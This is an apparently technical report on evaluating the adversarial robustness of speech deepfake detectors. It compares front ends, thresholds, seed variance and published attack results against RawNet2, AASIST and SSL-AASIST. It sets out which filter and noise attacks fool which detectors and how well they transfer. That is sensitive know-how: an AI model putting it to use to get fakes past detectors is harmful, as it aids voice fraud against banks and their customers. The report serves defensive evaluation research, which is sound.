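# Reporting adversarial robustness when detectors differ in front end and architecture

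## What is a detector, and what does it mean to call one robust?

A deepfake detector is a program that classifies a recording or an image as genuine or machine-made. Much of the work on speech began as protection for automatic speaker verification, the technology that lets a bank recognise a customer by voice, and the terms from that work are still used. Genuine speech is "bona fide", synthetic or converted speech is "spoofed", and the detector is often called a "countermeasure". Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a detector stays accurate when someone alters the input to make it fail.

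King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, finds that all current speech detectors share one design, a feature extractor followed by a classifier. The feature extractor, usually called the front end, turns the raw input into features, and the classifier, or back end, turns the features into a score. The design of the two parts together is the detector's architecture. A detector is an architecture whose parameters have been set by training, so two training runs of one architecture give two detectors that can behave differently.

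### From waveform to verdict

Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) introduced a detector called SSL-AASIST in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*. At 16,000 samples a second, a speech clip of about four seconds is a list of 64,600 numbers between −1 and 1. The detector's front end turns that list into 201 vectors, roughly one for every 20 milliseconds. Each vector holds 1,024 numbers, which an extra layer cuts to 128. The back end condenses the resulting grid in several steps to 160 numbers and computes two outputs from them, one for "bona fide" and one for "spoofed". Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, take the first output minus the second as the score, so a clip with outputs of 3.5 and −2.5 scores 6.0.

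Turning a score into a verdict requires an operating threshold, a cut-off fixed before use. Zhou and Wang's is 4.97, so a clip scoring 6.0 counts as genuine and one scoring 4.0 counts as fake. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, convert the two outputs to probabilities and count a clip as genuine above 0.5, which is the same as a cut-off of zero on the difference. A clip with a difference of 2 is therefore genuine with a probability of 88% by the *Malafide* rule, but fake by Zhou and Wang's. Retraining also changes the threshold. In *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), one baseline network's threshold was −1.38 after training on one dataset and 1.45 after training on another.

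The figure of 4.97 comes from the equal error rate (EER), the most common error measure in the field. Raising the threshold rejects more genuine speech and admits less fake speech, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Zhou and Wang measured an EER of 0.21% on 3,300 genuine and 28,362 spoofed clips from ASVspoof 2019 LA, the standard public benchmark for synthetic and converted speech. At that rate, about 7 genuine clips are rejected and about 60 fakes are accepted.

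Finding that meeting point requires labelled test data, which a detector in service does not have. Zhou and Wang therefore applied the threshold of 4.97 to In-the-Wild, a collection of actual deepfakes and genuine speech. The EER there was 11.2%, but at the old threshold the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. Evaluators can also choose the threshold according to the error they most want to avoid. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports the share of genuine speech rejected when the detector lets through only 1% of fakes. King points out that some genuine speech is misclassified at any operating point.

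### What a front end keeps

The oldest front ends in use are formulas. Linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC) measure the energy of short stretches of sound in equally spaced frequency bands of equal width, take the logarithm, and apply a cosine transform that summarizes the broad shape of the spectrum in a few numbers. Constant Q cepstral coefficients (CQCC) start from bands that widen as the frequency rises, which keeps the ratio Q of centre frequency to bandwidth constant. This gives finer frequency detail at low frequencies and finer timing at high ones. Both methods keep energy and discard phase, the position of each wave within its cycle.

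*An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this choice matters by comparing the two front ends on the same kind of back end, a simple statistical classifier. ASVspoof 2019 labels its speech generators A01 to A19. On A07 the EER was 0.00% with CQCC and 12.86% with LFCC; on A13 it was 26.15% with CQCC and 9.57% with LFCC. LFCC does retain the traces of A07, which lie above 7.6 kHz, since either front end gives an EER near zero when the classifier gets only the band from 7.6 to 8 kHz. With the full band, the rest of the spectrum masks those traces in LFCC. Small changes to a front end's formula also change which parts of the spectrum it emphasises. When CQCC was left on its original frequency scale, without the usual resampling to a linear one, the EER on A13 fell to 4.23% while the EER on A19 rose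 from 0.04% to 29.46%.

A second family works on the waveform itself. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, objected that standard features smooth the spectrum and may blur narrow details such as pitch. Their first layer is a bank of band-pass filters, each of the form

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n),

where n counts samples and f₁ and f₂ are the lowest and highest frequencies that the filter lets through. Training adjusts only those two numbers per filter. A bank of 80 filters, each 100 samples long, then has 160 adjustable numbers where an ordinary convolutional layer has 8,000. The output of each filter is still a waveform, so phase survives.

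Some detectors keep these filters fixed, although people often call them "learned filters". *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) fixes them because learning their frequencies led to overfitting on training data from only six speech generators. Its detector did much better than an LFCC system on A17, a generator that is notoriously hard to detect, but worse overall. The researchers suspected that A17 leaves its traces in the phase, but they had not yet tested this.

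The third family consists of large pretrained encoders. SSL-AASIST uses wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R, which has about 300 million parameters and was pretrained on recordings in 128 languages. Pretraining hides stretches of the signal and trains the network to tell the true content of each gap from distractors. It needs no labels or fake speech. Tak and her co-workers then fine-tuned the encoder, training it further together with the back end on labelled genuine and spoofed clips.

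No formula specifies what such an encoder discards. King notes that these representations capture linguistic content better and that their training does not aim to reconstruct the waveform, so they may lose some fine signal detail. Fine-tuning can recover whatever distinguishes the fakes in the training set, but it may make the detector worse at catching unfamiliar ones.

Image detectors divide in much the same way. Some networks take the pixels directly. Others start from a frequency transform of the image or from a noise residual, which is what remains after subtracting a smoothed copy. Others put a small classifier on a pretrained encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

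### RawNet2, AASIST and SSL-AASIST

Three speech detectors recur throughout the literature on this subject, and they make a convenient set because neighbours share parts.

RawNet2 began as a speaker-recognition network. Its sinc filters are followed by six residual blocks, which are groups of convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. A gated recurrent unit then processes the sequence in order and reduces it to 1,024 numbers, from which the last layers compute the two outputs.

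*AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) kept the sinc filters and the six residual blocks but treated the filter outputs as an image, with frequency along one side and time along the other. Its back end builds two graphs from this image, one with nodes for frequency regions and one with nodes for stretches of time. Graph attention updates each node with a weighted mix of the others, using weights computed from the clip, and a pooling step drops the lowest-scoring nodes. The network then joins the two graphs and adds a "stack node" that collects information from all the other nodes. Two parallel branches process the joint graph, and the network keeps the larger value at each position. The final summary consists of the maximum and average of the frequency nodes, the maximum and average of the time nodes, and the stack node. These five vectors of 32 numbers each make up the 160 numbers in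 the example above.

SSL-AASIST replaces AASIST's sinc filters with XLS-R and keeps most of the rest of the network. The original AASIST has 297,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many as XLS-R alone.

| | RawNet2 | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Fixed sinc filters | Sinc filters | wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R, fine-tuned |
| First part of the back end | Six residual blocks | Six residual blocks | Six residual blocks |
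| Second part of the back end | Gated recurrent unit | Graph attention | Graph attention, with an added attention layer in the best version |
| Speech used in training | ASVspoof 2019 LA | ASVspoof 2019 LA | The same, plus genuine speech in 128 languages |

"Share" is approximate here, because the RawNet2 in the original anti-spoofing paper has 128 sinc filters, the copy that Panariello and colleagues attacked has 20, and AASIST has 70. Where the front end stops is also partly a matter of convention. King counts AASIST's residual blocks as feature extraction, while Tak and her co-workers use "front-end" for the sinc layer alone, as this report does.

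Replacing AASIST with SSL-AASIST gives a first idea of how much each part contributes, at least on speech without adversarial perturbations. On ASVspoof 2021 LA, a later benchmark with telephone and codec distortions, Tak and colleagues found that changing the front end alone lowered the EER from 11.47% to 6.15%. With the added attention layer and artificially distorted training data, the sinc version reached 7.65% and the XLS-R version 0.82%. When they kept XLS-R but reduced the back end to a pooling layer, one graph layer and one linear layer, the EER rose only to 1.19%. The front end therefore mattered far more than the back end in this comparison. However, XLS-R was pretrained on a huge amount of speech, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of its design from that of its training data.

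A detector's name does not reliably identify which detector was tested. *SpAArSIST* (2026), a paper on a slimmer version of AASIST, describes AASIST as a back end that sits on a self-supervised front end, so its "AASIST" is roughly what others call SSL-AASIST. Even a correct name doesn't specify the training run, and results vary between runs. Jung and colleagues trained AASIST three times from different random starting points and got an average EER of 1.13%, with 0.83% for the best run.

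### Attacks, budgets and success rates

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. For a speech detector the usual case is a fake clip x that the detector catches, plus a small change δ that lifts the score over the threshold τ:

s(x) < τ, but s(x + δ) ≥ τ.

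With τ at 4.97, a fake that scores 1.0 before the change and 5.2 after it is an adversarial example.

The perturbation budget limits the size of δ. Without one the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the fake with a real recording. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) allow each sample of the waveform to change by at most 0.005, which is 0.25% of the range from −1 to 1. They also use a second kind of budget, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes at 1.0. Spread evenly over 64,600 samples, this comes to about 0.004 per sample, but it also permits large changes to a few samples. Readers therefore need to know which kind of limit a budget uses to interpret its value.

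In a white-box attack, the attacker tunes the change with full access to the target detector, the one whose errors are being measured. Kayhan and Yan attacked AASIST this way, using 600 spoofed clips that it had classified correctly. One attack within the 0.005 budget succeeded on 564 of them (94.0%), and the EER rose from 1.17% to 61.92%. An EER above 50% means that the attacked fakes tended to score as more genuine than the genuine speech.

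In a transfer attack, the attacker tunes the attack on one detector, the source, and applies it unchanged to another, the target. A distorting filter that Panariello and colleagues tuned on AASIST raised the EER of RawNet2 from 3.29% to as much as 23.93%. They call this setting "black-box", but other authors also use that term for an attacker who can query the target and see its outputs. Because the two attackers have quite different capabilities, "transfer" is the clearer term.

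An adaptive attack is designed against a particular target and any defences around it. An attack with white-box access to the detector is not adaptive if it ignores those defences. Kayhan and Yan's defence is a purifier, a generative model that cleans suspicious audio before it reaches the detector. Their main attacks had full access to the detector but ignored the purifier. Against those attacks, the EER on clean speech and the average EER on attacked speech added up to 5.61% for AASIST. When the attack also took the purifier into account, the sum was 25.00%, although this test used a smaller sample and a single kind of attack. Attempting an adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is robust either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried to test them adaptively.

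The attack success rate is the share of the target's correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a detector misses 50 out of 1,000 fakes with no attack, and an attack gets another 190 past it. The success rate is 190 of the 950 fakes it originally caught, or 20%. Panariello and colleagues instead count every filtered fake that scores above 0.5, including any that would have passed without the attack. If the original 50 still pass, their method gives 240 out of 1,000, or 24%, for the same attack.

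### A claim with six blanks

With these terms in hand, a robustness claim can take the form of one sentence:

> Detector ____, on data ____, at threshold ____, against attacks ____ within budget ____, errs on at most ____ of inputs.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke seven published defences for image classifiers, gives a similar example of how to state a robustness claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and changes no pixel value by more than 0.031. A claim about a speech detector also needs to state the threshold, because the same scores give different verdicts at different thresholds. Kayhan and Yan's result can be stated in this form, though it shows weakness rather than robustness. At its EER threshold, the publicly released AASIST misclassifies 94.0% of 600 previously correctly detected fakes from ASVspoof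 2019 LA under a 20-step white-box attack that changes no waveform sample by more than 0.005.

When a robustness claim omits a condition, readers will assume it holds for any value of that condition, which is more than the evidence supports. A claim with no stated budget covers changes of every size, yet one of the broken defences, which randomly switches off parts of an image classifier, still had 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and none at 0.031. If the claim doesn't name the attacks tested, it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. For another defence, which recodes pixel values before classification, accuracy was 80% under the original attack but 30% under a better one with the same budget. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence proposed without a stated threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers) is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

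Even when every blank is filled, "at most" applies only to the listed attacks on the tested inputs. Successful attacks show that errors exist, but a stronger attack within the same budget may find errors that the listed ones missed. The worst-case error rate on those inputs within that budget is therefore at least the percentage in the last blank, and may be higher.

The first blank, the detector, is the easiest to fill in incompletely, because a name seems to be enough. "AASIST" may refer to a network of 297,000 parameters or to one a thousand times larger, and to any of several training runs of either. If a paper tests one of these and concludes that a defence works "for speech deepfake detectors", it has generalised from a single set of trained weights to every front end and back end in use.

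## What follows from a test on a single detector?

Papers that test a single detector tend to end with one of four conclusions:

- This detector can be fooled.
- This detector resists attack.
- This attack works on detectors in general.
- This defence works on detectors in general.

One experiment can settle some of these and hardly touch the others.

One adversarial example is enough to prove that a detector can be fooled, and no later test can overturn that result. Kayhan and Yan's attack got 564 fakes past AASIST. Any one of them proves that AASIST can be fooled, and the total helps to measure how often that happens.

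Resistance is harder to establish than vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works, and one failed attack shows only that this attack didn't work. An off-the-shelf attack may also fail just because its makers tuned its settings on older defences. The strength of a claim of resistance therefore depends more on how hard someone tried to break this particular detector than on how many standard attacks it survived.

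Claims about detectors in general add a second unknown, which is how the untested detectors would have behaved. Let p_d be the attack's true success rate on detector d, p̂_d the rate measured on n clips, and P the average over all the detectors that the claim covers. Then

p̂_d − P = (p̂_d − p_d) + (p_d − P).

The bracket (p̂_d − p_d) is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 clips, its standard error is at most half a percentage point. The bracket (p_d − P) is the difference between this detector and the average, and it does not depend on n. If an attack succeeds on 94% of clips against one detector and on 20% against all the others, testing a million clips on that one detector will still give 94%. Testing a single detector also can't show how large the difference is likely to be, because measuring the spread between detectors requires at least two. The same reasoning applies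 to a defence.

A test on a single detector can refute a general claim, such as the claim that a defence works on every detector. A proof can also establish a general conclusion when only one detector has been tested. Zhou and Wang audited one detector, but they proved that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores changes the EER of any detector. They warn that the sizes of other effects they measured may vary across architectures.

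### Reasons to test only one

There are still good reasons to study one detector closely. A bank that screens calls with one detector needs to know how that detector fails, and an average over ten others would help it little. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that the motivation for a test should determine its method. Protecting one spam filter from outsiders calls for a very different evaluation from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system.

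Serious attacks also take work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. To build a benchmark of defences for image classifiers, they tried to run the public code from 211 papers. Most of it did not run after a few hours of effort, and they kept 46 of the papers. They then had AI agents try to break the defences. According to the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that someone had rewritten as teaching exercises, but 37% of those in their original research code. Better agents have probably made such attacks easier since then, but the gap suggests that much of the effort goes into understanding one particular implementation. A team that spreads a fixed amount of time over ten detectors will be tempted to run the same standard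 attack on all ten, and a low success rate may then only mean that the attack was a poor fit.

The strongest argument for depth, I would say on the evidence of recent speech studies, is repetition.

Two training runs of one design differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. A survey with one run per detector therefore cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the seed. Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, compared training objectives on AASIST3, a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 encoder and an AASIST-style back end. With one seed, an added objective lowered the average EER over five datasets from 34.9% to 30.7%, and a study with only that run would have reported an improvement. With another seed, it gave 57.5%, the worst of their 24 AASIST3 runs. The added objective had so little weight that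 it barely changed the training, so the apparent gain was almost certainly due to chance.

### Alavi's study of filter attacks

Alavi (2026), in *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, shows what studying one architecture in depth can achieve. The architecture is XLSR-AASIST (also called SSL-AASIST), trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The attack is Malafide, by Panariello and colleagues. An attacker with white-box access tunes one short filter, which changes the spectral balance of speech much as an equaliser does, and applies it to every fake. Alavi tuned each filter on one set of fakes and measured the EER on others. For the standard detector, the attack raised the EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 LA and from 11.0% to 37.2% on the real-world recordings of In-the-Wild. These figures have no perturbation budget because the study set no explicit limit on the filter's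 strength.

Developers often train detectors on randomly filtered speech to prepare them for unfamiliar channels. Alavi instead trained detectors with a bank of eight filters, adjusting the filters at each training step to increase the detector's errors. For the control group, Alavi used random filters of the same length, with the same kind of limit on filter energy. Training took about as long for both groups, at 6.9 minutes per pass through the data with the adjusted filters and 6.7 with the random ones. Both groups also had a consistency term, a penalty that applies when filtering a clip changes the detector's internal summary of it.

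Alavi preregistered two studies, fixing the hypotheses, data and tests in time-stamped files before any test results existed. Study 1 compared the version of each method that had done best on validation data. The main measure was EER averaged over the in-domain attack, telephone speech, unfamiliar codecs and unaltered In-the-Wild speech. The hypothesis failed, as the average was 6.77% with worst-case filters and 5.86% with random filters, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.71 to +1.51 points.

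The results suggested that Alavi had allowed the worst-case filters too much energy. Study 2 therefore gave both methods the same two reduced energy limits, added five new seeds to the original five, and used a test not previously run on any model, the filter attack on In-the-Wild. The EER under attack was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones. The difference was 8.02 points, with a 95% interval from 4.78 to 10.57, and worst-case filters did better for nine of the ten seeds. On the five new seeds alone, the gain was 7.06 points. However, on those seeds worst-case filters raised the EER by 2.14 points on unaltered In-the-Wild speech and by 0.79 points on unfamiliar codecs, compared with random filters.

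Two further checks show the value of staying with one architecture. Because the attack filters only fake speech, a detector could do well by rejecting anything that sounds filtered. Alavi tested for this shortcut by filtering the genuine speech too. The EERs were 24.7% with worst-case filters and 25.5% with random ones, so the detector was not relying on the shortcut, but the advantage over random filters in this test was less than one percentage point. Alavi also ran the attack three times as long on two seeds. The EERs rose from 32.3% to 36.1% and from 38.8% to 41.8%, so the published figures understate what a longer attack could do, but most of the gap between the methods remained.

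Alavi also compared these detectors with the standard one and with a version of the usual defence, which trains on speech with added noise chosen to mislead the detector. The table gives average EERs over five seeds.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019 LA, attacked | In-the-Wild, attacked | ASVspoof 2019 LA, unaltered | In-the-Wild, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 37.2% | 0.5% | 11.0% |
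| Random filters | 8.7% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 13.2% |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1% | 27.8% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 6.4% | 44.9% | 1.4% | 11.5% |

Most of these comparisons are exploratory. Alavi chose the energy limits for the two filter rows after seeing in-domain test results, which makes the in-domain figures for those rows look better than they should. On the new seeds, the 5.1% rose to 7.4%. The drop from 37.2% to 27.8% on In-the-Wild appeared for four of the five seeds, which is too few to call it reliable.

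The row for adversarial noise is the most instructive. In domain, this training more than halved the EER under a filter attack, from 14.0% to 6.4%. On In-the-Wild, it raised the EER from the standard detector's 37.2% to 44.9% (95% interval for the increase, 1.0 to 14.3 points). The two tests used the same architecture, training and attack method, and differed only in the speech and the filter tuned to it. Alavi tried a single untuned noise setting, so the result is weak evidence about how well noise-based training can work. But a paper that had tested this defence only in domain would have reported a clear success, which would not have held for real-world recordings even with the same detector.

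### One architecture, many detectors

Alavi lists "We tested one detector" among the study's limitations. The study used one architecture but dozens of sets of trained weights, and these did not behave alike. Across five seeds, the standard detector's EER on unaltered in-domain speech averaged 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Under attack, it averaged 14.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The two spreads are fairly similar relative to their averages, but papers usually report a defence's gain in points, and a gain of three or four points under attack could easily come from the seed.

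The choice of checkpoint matters as well. Training saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data, and the developer picks one to use. Alavi's usual rule picked the checkpoint with the lowest error on fakes from the same speech generators as the training data. In a follow-up with three seeds, Alavi also tried choosing it on fakes from other generators, with and without a brief attack. Both rules then faced a further set of unfamiliar generators:

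| Training | EER under attack, usual rule | EER under attack, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.4% | 18.3% |
| Worst-case filters, at one energy limit | 31.7% | 19.5% |

Under the usual rule, worst-case filters look like a large improvement. Under the new rule, the standard detector is about as robust and has about half the EER on unaltered speech (5.1% against 10.5%). Over all 48 runs of the follow-up, checkpoints chosen under the new rule came much earlier, from pass 1.6 on average instead of 7.1, and the EER under attack was 9.9 points lower. Alavi concludes that checkpoint choice changed the results more than any training change in the study. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from validation data, and the study used the same dataset to choose the checkpoints and to report the results. The standard detector's 18.3% also comes from a separate, longer training run. Still,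 whether a defence beats the standard recipe can evidently depend on how the checkpoint is chosen.

Variation between seeds can be even larger elsewhere. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They tested each with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within a budget alters the classifier's answer on a given image. The classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one budget, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of 100 images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between classifiers. The accuracies were close partly because Le and Cao stopped each training run when accuracy reached 99.4%, and some of the verifier's failures may reflect its limit of five minutes per image instead of a real weakness.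 Still, the spread in the verifier's success rate is far larger than the improvements in the eleven papers on certified robustness that they surveyed, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points and came without confidence intervals.

Other designs vary much less between training runs. An adversarially trained image classifier in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) had a standard deviation of 0.15 points in accuracy under attack over five runs. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.17 points in EER over three seeds for a speech detector whose pretrained encoder stays frozen. On In-the-Wild, *GLAD* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.61 points for its own detector and 18.24 for a rival design. The variation also depends on the test data. In *When Stillness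 Looks Fake* (2026), retrained copies of a video detector differed by at most 0.115 points of AUC on clips from the dataset used in training, but three of them ranged from 92.9 to 94.8 on another dataset. AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a random fake scores as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. Since nobody can tell in advance how much a detector's results will vary, the only way to find out is to train it several times.

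More seeds do not make up for missing architectures, however. Wang and Yamagishi (2021), in *A Comparative Study on Recent Neural Spoofing Countermeasures for Synthetic Speech Detection*, trained 36 speech detector designs six times each. One design's EER ranged from 4.26% to 14.86% across its runs. They then averaged the scores of several detectors, which helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. Averaging six runs of one LFCC design gave an EER of 2.22%, compared with 2.67% for its best single run. For another LFCC design, the average did worse than the best run. Averaging detectors with three different front ends gave an EER of 1.07%, although no single run of those designs had done better than 2.67%. Wang and Yamagishi suspect that runs of the same design rely on similar patterns in the speech. Their test involved no adversarial attacks, but it gives a reason to expect that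 ten seeds of one architecture will share weaknesses that another front end lacks, and vice versa.

Lysikova and colleagues saw something similar when they fully fine-tuned four other detectors with different training objectives. No objective gave the lowest EER on all four. Plain cross-entropy, the standard objective, was lowest on two, and a variant called label smoothing was lowest or tied for lowest on the other two. One adversarial objective came second on one detector but failed completely on another, where the detector gave every clip the same score. These were single runs, so they cannot establish which objective is best for which detector.

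### Does a white-box test make other detectors unnecessary?

One argument for testing only a single detector is that a white-box attacker can do anything a less informed attacker can. Carlini and colleagues accordingly say that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. By this argument, a detector that withstands the most powerful attacker needs no further testing.

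To see how far this goes, let E_f(δ) be the error rate of detector f when an attacker makes the changes δ, and let B be the set of all changes within the budget. The worst case for f is

W_f = max E_f(δ) over all δ in B.

Suppose an attacker tunes changes δ_g on another detector g and keeps them within the budget. Then δ_g is in B, so E_f(δ_g) ≤ W_f. No such transfer attack can do more damage to f than the worst case, whichever detector it was tuned on, so someone who knows W_f can judge f without testing any transfer attacks.

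In practice nobody knows W_f exactly, since a white-box attack gives only a lower bound on it. If the attack's search works badly, for example because a defence hides the gradients that guide it, a transfer attack may do better than the white-box attack. Alavi checked for this by comparing the two. For all twelve filter-trained configurations, filters tuned on the standard detector did less damage than filters tuned on the detector itself, as expected if the white-box attack was working. The bound also covers only the changes in B, so a low error rate under added noise does not show how the detector handles filters that fall outside the noise budget.

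Even an exact value of W_f does not bound W_h for another detector h, because W_h is the maximum of a different function. A worst-case error rate of 5% on f is compatible with any worst-case rate on h. The argument shows that other source detectors are unnecessary for judging f, but it gives no reason to leave out other target detectors when the claim is about a defence.

The next detector may be a retrained copy of the last one. Le and Cao discuss the suggestion that a developer could train several copies and keep the most robust, since verification applies to a specific model, not its architecture. They object that this treats the random seed as a setting to tune after the test, and that gains from a lucky seed give little confidence that the model has learned anything real. The suggestion has more merit than they allow for someone who deploys a single model, because a proof about particular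 weights and inputs holds regardless of how the seed was chosen. But luck on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. When Le and Cao split their test images in half, the classifiers' results on the two halves correlated strongly for handwritten digits, but for photographs of the surface of Mars the correlation was as low as 0.31. If the operator later retrains the detector to cover new speech generators, the old result applies to weights that are no longer in use.

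## Do results on speech detectors survive a change of front end?

In 2023, Panariello and colleagues tuned their Malafide filters on each of three detectors and tested all three as targets. RawNet2 and AASIST share a sinc front end, and the third detector was SSL-AASIST. For each source detector, they tuned a separate filter for each of the thirteen speech generators in the test part of ASVspoof 2019 LA, at seven filter lengths from 65 to 4,097 coefficients. They used half of the fakes for tuning and the other half to measure the EER. The table gives the highest EER across the seven lengths.

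| Filters tuned on | EER of RawNet2 | EER of AASIST | EER of SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no filter) | 3.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 23.9% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| RawNet2 | 22.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| SSL-AASIST | 12.0% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The three rows conflict on whether filter attacks transfer better between detectors with the same kind of front end. The AASIST row suggests that they carry over between such detectors and mostly fail against a pretrained encoder. But filters tuned on RawNet2 raise its own EER to 22.0% and that of AASIST only to 2.4%, although both detectors have sinc-based front ends, so a common front end seems to help the attacker very little. Filters tuned on SSL-AASIST, which has a completely different front end, give mixed results. RawNet2's EER reaches 12.0% under these filters, while AASIST does better with them than without them at every length.

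Results vary less within columns than within rows. RawNet2 reaches at least 12% whichever detector the attacker tuned on, while AASIST and SSL-AASIST exceed 4% only under filters tuned on themselves. A study with only one unseen target would therefore report that these attacks transfer well if the target was RawNet2, but hardly at all if it was AASIST. Similarity between detectors cannot fully explain this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions, yet the attack adds 20.6 points when tuned on AASIST and tested on RawNet2, and only 1.6 points in the reverse direction.

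Peak figures also overstate what an attacker could expect to achieve, because the attacker would have to choose a filter length without seeing the target's scores. The 23.9% EER for RawNet2 came from filters with 2,049 coefficients. Filters with 513 coefficients did the most damage to AASIST, but they gave an EER of 11.2% for RawNet2 and 0.2% for SSL-AASIST. At four of the seven lengths, filters tuned on AASIST made SSL-AASIST more accurate than with no attack.

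RawNet2's EER peaked at 23.9% under the transfer attack and 22.0% under the white-box attack, so the white-box search missed the worst case. The effect of filter length also suggests this. A long filter can reproduce any shorter one if its extra coefficients are zero, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as the permitted length grows. Yet RawNet2's EER under the white-box attack fell from 22.0% at 513 coefficients to 11.9% at 4,097. The 12.3% for SSL-AASIST may also understate the worst case, since Alavi later measured an average of 14.0% under the same type of attack.

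The advantage of SSL-AASIST grew when Panariello and colleagues combined each detector with a speaker verification system, so that a fake had to seem genuine and match the target speaker's voice. With 257 coefficients, filters tuned on SSL-AASIST raised the detector's own EER to 6.8%, but raised the combined system's EER only from 1.46% to 1.57%. Filters tuned on AASIST raised the EER of its combined system from 1.23% to 11.21%. Panariello and colleagues think that fooling SSL-AASIST, the larger detector, takes so much distortion that the voice no longer passes as the target speaker's. A detector used alone would not get this extra protection.

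### Spectrogram and waveform front ends

Most published attacks add a small noise-like change instead of filtering the speech. Wang, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks Against Speech Deepfake Detectors*, tuned such changes on two convolutional networks, ResNet and SENet, which take a spectrogram as input. The attacks raised the EER above 99% for ResNet and above 70% for SENet. Changes made directly to the waveform raised the EER of unseen spectrogram detectors by roughly 10 to 20 points, but barely affected the EER of RawNet2, which takes the raw waveform as input.

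This comparison is better controlled than the one with SSL-AASIST because all four detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA with the same procedure, so pretraining data cannot explain the difference. The back ends do differ, however, so the result cannot be attributed to the front end alone. Wang, Salvi and colleagues also attacked ResNet, SENet and RawNet2 jointly. RawNet2 was again the hardest to fool, even though this attack used its gradients. It may therefore have resisted the transferred noise partly because it is harder to attack in general, at least with this method.

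*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors*, a June 2026 preprint, covers more kinds of front end. Its attacks are universal perturbations, in which the attacker computes one change and reuses it on every clip. The source detector was always AASIST. The other targets were a ResNet with LFCC features, a light convolutional network with CQCC features, and a recurrent network, which processes a clip as a sequence. The fakes came from four vocoders, programs that turn a spectrogram into a waveform as the last step of speech synthesis.

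The table shows average success rates over the four vocoders for five of the eight attacks. It also gives an automatic transcriber's word error rate as a rough check on whether the attack damaged the audio. The error rate on unattacked speech was 4.0%.

| Attack tuned on AASIST | Word error rate | AASIST | LFCC | CQCC | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral change, many steps (PGD) | 5.2% | 39.5% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
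| Waveform noise, one step (FGSM) | 17.5% | 0.0% | 75.3% | 100.0% | 74.8% |
| Waveform noise, many steps (BIM) | 12.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 74.5% |
| Waveform noise, many steps from a random start (PGD) | 4.0% | 34.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 35.5% |
| Waveform noise with a penalty on its size (Carlini–Wagner) | 4.1% | 83.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.4% |

The one-step noise gave the most surprising results. AASIST, the detector it was meant to fool, missed 5.5% of the fakes before the attack and none afterwards. The same noise succeeded on 75% of clips against the LFCC model and 100% against the CQCC model. A team that tested the attack only on AASIST would have discarded it as useless.

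"Success" means something different for AASIST than for the other three targets. AASIST classifies clips as real or fake, and an attack succeeds when a fake passes as real. The other models identify the vocoder that produced a clip, and any wrong answer counts as a success. A clip attributed to the wrong vocoder has not necessarily passed as human speech, so the 100% success rate against the CQCC model does not measure how often fakes would get past a CQCC detector.

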